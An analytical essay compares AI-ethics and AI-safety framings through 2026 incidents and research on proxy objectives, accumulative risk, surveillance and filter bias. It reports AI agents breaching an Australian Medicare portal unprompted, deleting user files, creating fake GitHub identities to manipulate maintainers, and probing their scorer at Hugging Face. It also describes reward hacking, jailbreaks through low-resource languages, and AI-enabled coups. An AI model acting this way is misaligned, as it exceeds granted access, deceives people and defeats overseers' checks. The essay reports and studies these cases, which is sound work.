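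Reports differ on how private the data was. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) says that the portal contained private information but that the agents did not reach anyone's medical records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) describes aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of such access. If they are right, the agent broke into a government computer without violating anyone's privacy.

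The government objected to the agent's behaviour more than to the loss of data. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had not been heavily protected, but he was concerned that the agent had bypassed the protection without being asked to. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

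### A strike on a school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 dead in total and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American forces were using Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence system. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

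People disagree about how much AI contributed to the deaths. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. It also cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as causes. Erfan (2026) repeats these findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates AI's role, since it was one of several causes. David Petraeus, a retired American general, says AI helped with targeting but believes a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

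These accounts could all be true, because a human can approve a target that software recommended based on old records. The Pentagon could settle much of the question by releasing the findings of an investigation that began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It had still not released them in late November.

### Time and certainty

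Researchers often label the two sets of concerns "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels mix up four choices:

- *Capabilities*: whether to study current AI or much more advanced systems.
- *Impacts*: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- *Certainty*: whether to study well-understood problems or more speculative ones.
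- *Extremity*: whether to study harm of every size or concentrate on the largest.

Each of these differences is a matter of degree, and a position on one does not determine a position on the others. If a bank uses today's software to refuse mortgages in Hispanic neighbourhoods, those families could be poorer for generations. This would be a long-term effect of a current system, and Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that the usual labels lead researchers to neglect questions about such effects.

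The line between present and future also fails to separate the two framings because misalignment, which is central to the existential-risk argument, may already be causing harm. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, relays developers' reports that the model deleted their files without permission, and attributes this partly to misalignment.

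Arguments about when superhuman AI will arrive can also obscure the real disagreement. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom differed over how important and useful it was to work on the risk already.

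In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about advanced AI for "the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars", since the problem was too remote for anyone to work on productively. That doubt was reasonable then, but it is much weaker now that researchers can study agents that break into real systems. Mainstream politics has tended to dismiss misalignment as science fiction in the past couple of years, according to Open Forum's *Running amok*, an Australian commentary, but Australia has since closed a government portal because of it.

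Much is also uncertain within the trustworthy-AI framing. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates or whether Character.AI's chatbots caused any deaths. Extinction is far more speculative than either of these claims, but many of the steps that might lead to it are not.

### Scale and victims

The size of a harm doesn't show which framing it belongs to, though Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between working on extreme problems and working on well-understood ones may be a central reason the research community divided. The deaths at Minab were an extreme harm, yet people who investigate such strikes mostly ask about accountability, not superintelligence. In *Maven's dawn*, for example, Shabibi (2026) studied early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Small harms can also add up, as when a pricing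 tool wrongly costs 100 million people £100 each and does £10 billion of damage. Researchers who worry about extinction, on the other hand, spend much of their time on tiny incidents, such as a model cheating on a programming test.

Mass surveillance and manipulation can affect a whole population and are on most lists of AI ethics concerns, so the two framings also can't be cleanly separated by whether a harm falls on some groups or on everyone. The distinction is still partly right, because extinction would affect all groups alike. It would therefore satisfy any measure of group fairness, and people who fear it must object on other grounds.

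Moral beliefs also affect what people work on. Someone who thinks society should help the worst-off first has a reason to study today's injustices, even if they accept that AI might cause extinction. Someone who thinks future people matter as much as those alive now has more reason to study extinction, because it would prevent all later generations from existing.

### Institutions and machines, justice and control

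Minab seems to have been a failure of institutions, while the Medicare breach involved both the agent's actions and OpenAI's decisions. O'Connor reports former officials' view that AI systems in the war largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The Medicare agent went beyond its task, but OpenAI had chosen to run it without the usual safeguards and took almost three months to tell the Australian government.

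The existential-risk argument also depends on institutions, since companies have to use a dangerous system and governments have to fail to stop it. Misuse doesn't require the AI to have bad goals. Sycophancy, on the other hand, is a training failure, and it is already harming people who ask chatbots for advice.

The AI ethics community is better described as wanting justice, and the AI safety community as wanting control. After a harmful decision, an AI ethics researcher is likely to ask who was wronged and what they are owed, while an AI safety researcher is more likely to ask whether anyone could have stopped the system. Most people have reason to want both. People need some control over a system to correct its injustices, and human oversight is one of the European expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. But a dictator with perfectly controlled AI could still commit terrible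 injustices.

### What counts as evidence

People who use the trustworthy-AI framing rely mainly on audits, testimony and court records. In a hiring case, for example, they want to hear from an applicant who didn't get the job, or to compare thousands of applications. Those who use the existential-risk framing rely more on capability tests, forecasts and *threat models*, which are step-by-step accounts of how a disaster could happen.

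Each side has good reasons to find the other's evidence weak. A threat model describes something that hasn't happened, forecasts of extinction differ enormously, and a laboratory test may be too artificial to reveal much about ordinary use. Audits and court records, in turn, cover only systems already in use. The absence of any past AI takeover is reassuring only if future systems resemble past ones, and after a permanent loss of control it would be too late to learn from the records.

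Records also depend on the people who keep them. The Pentagon holds most of the evidence on Minab. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that even Dario Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike. In the Medicare case, Australia's security agencies missed the breach, and the government learned of it only because OpenAI searched its own logs.

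Some incidents now provide both kinds of evidence. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes 19 actions by models during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, 17 of them by Claude Mythos. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate people who maintain software there. Researchers traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they were not separate cases. But the test reached real people, and an investigator could collect their testimony.

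The two sides may weigh such an incident differently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face showed no sign of the more worrying threat of scheming, in which an AI pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. But Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in whatever the agents' motives were.

### The meaning of "safety"

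Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would remove the boundary by redefining "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, they propose that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. Work on bias and privacy would then be safety research, as would work on terrorism or loss of control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but that these researchers often treat work on bias as marginal in practice.

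The boundaries of a field influence who works together, what gets funded and whom politicians consult as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want researchers who study social harms to have a voice in political discussions of safety, and people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, give three reasons not to tie safety to extinction. Doing so may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the risk of extinction against safety measures in general. Their review of 383 papers found extensive practical work on current systems. This is good evidence that safety research is broader than its reputation suggests, but the search ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk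 takes place.

One objection to the broad definition is that a field covering every harm has no focus. A study of data centres' water use and a method for detecting deceptive models would both be AI safety research. A government could set up an institute to watch for loss of control, spend the money on something easier, and still say it was funding safety. Judging projects on their merits wouldn't fully solve this, because people disagree about how to compare thousands of unfair loan decisions with a small chance of extinction.

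Medicine can cover both broken legs and cancer because its specialties have their own names, and AI safety could do the same. The broad meaning of "safety" is better for deciding whom a government should hear from when it discusses the subject, and a narrow term such as "loss of control" is better for stating the purpose of a particular team or budget.

### Whether humanity could recover

The distinction that holds up best under these tests is how much depends on whether humanity can recover. In the existential-risk framing, an event matters mainly because of how it affects, or what it reveals about, the chance that humanity will permanently lose the power to correct its mistakes. A violation of someone's rights matters in itself within the trustworthy-AI framing, whether or not humanity could recover from it.

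This explains why the events of 2026 would rank in opposite orders under the two framings. The Medicare breach did little direct damage, and the data is now public. In the trustworthy-AI framing, it was a fairly minor security failure that OpenAI reported badly. In the existential-risk framing, it was much more important, because an agent that couldn't reach its goal broke in without anyone telling it to, and nobody noticed for weeks.

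The strike on Minab killed at least 123 children, and few violations on any list are worse. But it did not threaten humanity's survival, so within the existential-risk framing it matters mainly as a sign of how readily armies rely on machines for decisions about killing. It would be callous to see the strike only this way, but a person can worry about extinction and still think the children's deaths matter in themselves.

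Some cases fit both framings. A dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself permanent would violate people's rights every day and might also end humanity's power over its future. The distinction is still useful, partly because it explains the disagreement about evidence. People can often wait for proof of harm before changing course if they can recover from the mistake, but otherwise they have to decide beforehand, using threat models and forecasts that wouldn't meet a court's standard of proof.

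## Shared causes, shared methods and conflicting remedies

The same engineering mistake may lead to harms that humanity could recover from and harms that it could not. Developers often can't measure what they want, so they train a system on a proxy objective instead. One of the best-documented cases comes from American health care.

### A proxy for illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated health problems extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital.

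The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white. The software, which did not use race, gave each patient a risk score every year. The hospital automatically selected the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%. In effect, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia.

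The software did this because it used a patient's predicted cost for the following year as a sign of how ill the patient was. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insured patients may still go without care because they lack transport or time off work, or distrust doctors. Suppose white patients get all the care they need and Black patients get 80% of it. A programme that takes everyone whose care costs at least $10,000 would then accept white patients who need $10,000 of care, but Black patients only if they need $12,500.

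The software's cost predictions were well calibrated. Among patients with the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor comparing the predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

To test whether the choice of target was to blame, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data and looked at the 3% of patients each one ranked highest.

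| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but missed some expensive patients. The researchers estimated that removing the bias entirely would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. But that simulation used patients' actual health, which a real programme has to predict, so the table is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

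Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but barely corrected the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Human oversight is a standard remedy under both framings, but it did little here because the doctors started from a misleading score.

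The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new prediction target that combined health with cost, which required no new mathematics and cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### From a bad measure to reward hacking

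A proxy can cause more trouble when a system can act to raise its own score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates reward hacking with an office-cleaning robot that satisfies its reward formula but defeats the designer's purpose. If the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns its reward for using bleach, because offices normally get cleaner when more bleach is used, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example illustrates *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

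OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average about 20% higher than human players without finishing the race.

The boat and the health software have the same fault, but in the health software's case the gap between cost and illness was already in the records. An agent that searches for high scores can create a gap that did not exist when its designers chose the measure. This is harder to repair, because the agent may find a way to exploit the new measure too. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several measures, or planting a loophole as a trap and stopping any agent that uses it, but they accept that a capable agent might recognise the trap. This concern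 is no longer hypothetical, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly trying to learn how their scorer worked.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object that this account assumes designers mean well and make mistakes. A company may knowingly choose an objective that hurts someone else. Netflix, for example, released customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. The health case is less clear, because part of the programme's purpose was to save money. An insurer that cared only about money would have wanted to predict cost itself, so cost would not have been a proxy for anything else. The software would have been aligned with the insurer's wishes and still unfair to Black patients.

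Better objectives also don't fix careless organisations. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, but Raji and Dobbe point out that federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Managers could check whether the people supervising the cars were watching the road, but rarely did.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

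Harms that AI ethicists study might also lead to an existential catastrophe without any AI system trying to take over. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways an existential catastrophe could happen. *Decisive* risk is the possibility that one abrupt event, typically caused by a misaligned superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. *Accumulative* risk is the possibility that many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

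The argument for accumulative risk has five premises:

1. Many different AI systems each cause limited harm.
2. The harm spreads through connected parts of the economy, politics and the military.
3. The harms make one another worse. For example, people resist surveillance, and the government responds with more of it.
4. Society gradually loses its ability to correct its mistakes.
5. A further shock then causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

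Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated news has made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and people already divided by fabricated news begin to riot. Governments are too busy with crises at home to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

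Smaller harms such as manipulation and surveillance could add to existential risk by weakening institutions, even if neither could destroy civilisation directly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a great shock such as a war or a pandemic comes every ten years. If institutions are strong, each shock has a 0.1% chance of causing permanent collapse, or about 1% over a century. If weaker institutions raise the chance to 1% per shock, the total for the century is almost 10%.

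The main objection is that societies recover, as humanity has survived the collapse of many civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This supports the premise that harm spreads, but it is weaker evidence that the harm would be permanent. The world economy was growing again in 2021, and the same connections that spread the virus helped researchers develop vaccines.

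The argument is strongest where the damage prevents recovery. People may never remove a government that can identify every opponent, whereas engineers can repair a power grid. The argument is much weaker for harms such as biased hiring, which is unjust but would not obviously stop a society from surviving a war. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. Critics could say that nobody can predict how so many harms will interact. Kasirzadeh answers that this uncertainty is a reason to monitor them for early warnings, though researchers would still have to work out what level of damage is dangerous.

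### Concentration of power

Concentration of power can be a concern under either framing. Raji and Dobbe argue that those who control an AI system can impose their priorities on people with less money and influence, who may have no say in the design. Some AI safety researchers worry about a more extreme form of this imbalance. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing a country has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but that AI could do much of their work. A small group might then take power if it had exclusive access to the best systems, or had secretly built them to be loyal to it. This could happen even if the systems were perfectly aligned with their owners.

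The two framings agree less about remedies. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risk calls for central control of advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons, and accumulative risk calls for many separate regulators that share information. She would combine the two. But central control also concentrates power that someone could seize. If licensing left only three companies with the most capable systems, inspectors could watch them more easily, and a president who wanted to misuse those systems would have only three companies to pressure.

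### Where the research overlaps

The two communities share many research problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from AI ethics with 1,780 from AI safety and found that both address opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The communities often approach the same problem differently. In governance, for example, AI ethics researchers mostly ask who is accountable for a harm, while AI safety researchers are more concerned with whether the system is technically reliable.

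Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have very similar complaints about testing. According to one AI ethics paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, many benchmarks never clearly define what they measure. An AI safety paper finds that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might only be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. Much of the same advice could help people check both fairness benchmarks and lie detectors for AI.

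The most striking overlap is in learning human values. Researchers in both communities develop ways to find out what people want and train systems to follow it. Some papers use a safety method, such as training a model on people's preferences, to study an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. Other researchers doubt that any single training target could represent people who deeply disagree, and making a system follow its target more reliably would not resolve that doubt.

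Almost no work on technical *robustness* combines the concerns of both fields. Robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or someone attacks it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 papers that seriously engaged with both fields and brought their concerns together. None dealt with robustness against attacks, compared with about 20% of the papers that did not engage with the other field. At that rate, about twelve of the 59 would have. An AI model sorted the papers by how they engaged with the other field, and one researcher assigned topics from titles and abstracts, so some labels are probably wrong. But the gap is too large for a few mistakes to explain.

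One protection can weaken another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that making a system learn both robustly and privately is harder than achieving either alone. Privacy rules can also force developers to use a worse substitute for the data they need. Raji and Dobbe describe a cancer advice system based on IBM's Watson, on which a hospital in Houston spent $62 million. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so the system relied on medical guidelines and journal articles instead. Its advice was often too general to use, and the project ended without doctors trusting it with real patients.

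### Monitoring users and protecting their privacy

A company that wants to stop people from getting help with a biological weapon has to check what its users ask. Doing so could prevent a catastrophe, but it takes some privacy away from users, nearly all of whom are innocent. They include vaccine researchers and people who would not ask a medical question if they thought an employee might read it.

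Automatic filters ease this conflict because they can block an answer without anyone reading the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reported that filters on questions and answers cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. In principle, such a filter does not need to keep a record of what it checks.

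But someone could split a dangerous project into many innocent-looking questions and ask them from several accounts. To catch this, a company has to keep records and link them across accounts. Anthropic's Clio, a system described in 2024, offers a partial solution. It groups similar conversations, writes summaries that leave out personal details, and normally shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. This can reveal a network of spam accounts. It is much less useful against one person working alone on a pathogen, because the minimum size, like differential privacy, is meant to hide individuals.

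No known design removes this part of the conflict. A company can reduce the damage by keeping only flagged conversations, deleting them after a fixed time and recording which employees open them. Those limits also need to bind any later owner. Character.AI's creditors tried to make money from its records, including its risk scores for distressed users.

### Publishing research and preventing misuse

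Open publication lets outsiders check a company's claims and lets people with little money use its work. If a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, researchers can examine the model for bias, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to anyone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also quote an argument that open weights protect users if a company changes its strategy. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies.

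One way to ease the conflict is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them this material with up to 300 million tokens of text, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a question. The method is also less promising for preventing hacking, because repairing security flaws requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting them.

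Research findings create a similar problem. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, which rely on different mathematics. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

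Secrecy gives organisations time to switch to the newer standards before criminals learn how to attack the old ones. It can't last indefinitely, because other laboratories can look for the same weaknesses. In the meantime, outside cryptographers can't judge how serious the findings are, and a small bank can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, with the critical ones done earlier. The two companies and the US government know things about other people's security that those people don't, a small example of the concentration of power that both framings warn about.

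Security researchers usually handle this conflict with *coordinated disclosure*. They privately tell a product's maker about a flaw, wait for a repair, and then publish the details, often after 90 days. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes much longer, so the wait would have to be longer too. Independent experts can check the findings during the wait. The companies could also break a test key made by an outside cryptographer. This would prove that an attack worked without revealing the method, though attackers would learn which kind of cryptography to study. Secrecy is much easier to defend if it has an end date and someone independent has checked the claim.

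### Content filters and dialect

Filters that remove abuse can also silence the people they should protect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that filters were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if the author was African American. Part of the problem was that the people who labelled the training examples often mistook harmless phrases in African American English for insults. Albert Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 that training language models to avoid abusive text also made them worse at handling African American English.

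A stricter filter stops more abuse but also removes more harmless posts. Black users may be harmed either way, since a loose filter lets through racist abuse aimed at them and a strict one deletes their own messages. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that researchers describe such racial harm as "bias" even when a safety measure caused it. Only three of the 254 papers on race that they identified at ten AI conferences described racial harm in terms of safety. The wording matters if a company delays a release over a safety failure but only records a bias.

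This conflict is the easiest of the three to reduce, because many of the errors come from bad labels. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect it was probably in. Better labels can make a filter more accurate without making it more lenient. Relaxing the filter for one dialect would be worse, because abusive users could imitate that dialect to get past it.

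Safeguards can also be too weak in languages that developers neglect. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by trying several of these languages. Training safeguards on a wider range of speech could make them both fairer and harder to evade. A company can test for both kinds of error with text from paid volunteers, without guessing its users' race.

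## Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Critics of the existential-risk framing often say that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. This complaint combines several claims, and the evidence is better for some than for others. Some people argue instead that extinction would be so bad that preventing it should come before nearly everything else.

### From the 2023 letters to Jacob Coxon's resignation

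In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs, but also about "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. In May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. They called preventing extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

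The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, answered the first letter within days. The letter had supported its case by citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Gebru and three colleagues on the risks of large language models. The four researchers agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype" around them. They argued that companies were already exploiting workers and taking people's data, and that regulators should hold those companies accountable.

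The dispute revived in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said the rush to superintelligence was "gambling with our lives" and that Anthropic was racing to get there first because it considered itself the only responsible laboratory (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Within days, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower development.

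In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argued that whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) dismissed the idea of extinction by 2030 and complained that constant attention to it had made things worse. But he also defended Coxon against false claims about Coxon's career, and valued his account of what people inside the companies think.

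### Four separate claims

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' argument in two steps. First, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

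Second, if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from present harm. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harm. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some distraction is possible. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause, so they are not neutral.

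Their version also combines complaints that need different kinds of evidence, and leaves out a moral one. The table separates them.

| Subject | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The public and lawmakers can attend to only so much. Extinction takes up attention that would otherwise go to present harm. | Present harm gets less attention. |
| Money and talent | Funders and researchers have limited money and time. Work on extinction uses some that would otherwise go to present harm. | Fewer people work on present harm, with less money. |
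| Company interests | Warnings of extinction make AI products look powerful and executives look like the experts to consult. Investors then pay more, and lawmakers let companies shape the rules. | Companies profit from the warnings and avoid responsibility for harm they have already done. |
| Unequal concern | AI already threatens some marginalised people. Those who call for emergency action only when AI threatens everyone have passed over these earlier threats. | They imply that harm to marginalised people matters less. |

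### Public attention

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, agrees that people should worry about an apocalypse, but in November 2026 he told Mills (2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*) that they may become unable to talk about anything else. He wants governments to work out how to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

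The best test of this claim so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three online experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some read about it as a catastrophic risk, others about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried people were about each kind of danger. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who had just read about catastrophe should have been less worried about present problems.

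Headlines about an AI catastrophe made people more afraid of one but did not reduce their concern about present harm, which was much greater to begin with. The problems that worried people more included biased decisions and job losses, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people worry less about present harm. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage. It also can't show how talk of extinction affects funding or legislation, because people can tell a survey that they are very worried about both, but a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both.

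Warning of extinction also seems to have been a poor way to get attention, at least until 2026. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper also found that few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 letters, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots spread in August 2025. In various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control, so they don't dismiss the idea, but it seems to move them less than stories about children do.

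This result was unwelcome to Trippenbach and colleagues, campaigners who want the public to demand protection from AI's most extreme risks. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine a danger unlike any they have experienced. They advise campaigning on jobs and children instead, which would draw more attention to present harm.

Both studies came out before Coxon's resignation, after which extinction was in the news for weeks. Mollick may be right about that period even if the claim was wrong in 2025. But the same news gave critics a larger audience. Gebru gave interviews to *Wired* and the news programme *Democracy Now!* within a month, but the interviewers wanted to discuss extinction. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she describes having to tell journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist", time she could have spent discussing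 data centres or working conditions.

### Money and talent

The available figures do not suggest that AI ethics organisations lost funding when the 2023 letters appeared. The Ford Foundation, one of their main supporters, gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

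Foundations often take months to approve a grant, however, so Ford may have decided on some of these before the letters had any influence. No one knows what the foundations would have given otherwise. Some funders have offered larger sums for AI safety. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. But this counts as distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. Open Philanthropy also funded malaria prevention and work on pandemics, which seem likelier alternatives than audits of hiring software.

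Public institutions provide better evidence for the critics. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the government promised to study everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy in 2026. In both cases, attention to extreme risks displaced some attention to present harm. But fear of extinction may not have been the main reason in Britain, because the renamed institute concentrated on security and crime, including present harms such as fraud and child abuse images.

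Nobody has good figures on how much the two concerns compete for researchers. A researcher who spends a week looking for deception in a model can't spend that week auditing a lender. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic text from training data, which someone worried about present harm might put first but someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective. A company with one small team would have to choose between these priorities. But a researcher who studies reward hacking may never have wanted to work on lending, and about half of the regular authors in Roytburg and Miller's survey had used the vocabulary of both fields.

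### What companies gain

Gebru objects mainly to who benefits from the executives' warnings. She told Duran that the "coded message" is that AI will bring utopia if the executives control it and an apocalypse if they don't. She connects the warnings to the companies' hopes of winning defence contracts and selling shares to the public. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru accuses executives of marketing their products as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". She says they want to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls the result *regulatory capture*, meaning that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Two days before the interview, AI executives had gone to the White House to sign voluntary safety standards.

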